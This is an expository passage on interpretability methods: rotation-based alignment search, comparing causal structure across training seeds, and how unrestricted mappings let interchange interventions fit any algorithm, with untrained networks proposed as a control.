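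A variable may be spread over many units, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns a rotation of the activity to find the directions that encode the variable, and exchanges only the activity along those directions. *Model Alignment Search* extends the idea to exchanges between networks. It learns one rotation for each network, transfers the part of the activity that matters for a chosen behaviour, and checks whether the receiving network responds correctly to the new value. This can be stricter than stitching, and it needs less computation for three or more networks, because stitching requires a separate layer for each pair.

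*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared causal structure across seeds in a two-layer transformer and in a Pythia model with about 70 million parameters. In the late layers of the small transformer, at least 98% of sparse autoencoder features matched a feature in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Paulo and Belrose, who found much less overlap, required 0.7. Yet predictions about the causal roles of individual components did not transfer between seeds, with correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The study attributes this mismatch to a rotation between the seeds' activity. If so, the seeds may carry out the same steps along different axes, and the failed predictions are not evidence of different algorithms.

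### When the mapping is too flexible

Interchange interventions depend on a mapping between activity and the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the mapping is unrestricted. One of these conditions is that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.

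In the addition example, an unrestricted mapping could decode all three numbers from the activity and compute that the output should now be 12. It could then insert the activity that the network normally produces for another input that adds up to 12, such as (5, 4, 3). The network would pass the tests for both *x* + *y* and *y* + *z* this way, whichever sum it actually computes. In the study's experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights reached almost perfect interchange accuracy.

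Restricting the mapping to rotations or other linear maps prevents much of this, but it could miss a variable that a network represents nonlinearly. The study recommends linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise balancing the mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Even with a restricted mapping, an intervention may produce the expected output through a different mechanism from the one under test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines such cases, but its methods for detecting them are not yet stable. Repeating one experiment on a different graphics processor changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

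Testing on new inputs doesn't solve the problem of flexible mappings, because the mappings in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also worked on unseen test data. Untrained networks are a more useful control. If they pass the test with a certain kind of mapping, then passing with that kind of mapping is little evidence that two trained networks share an algorithm.
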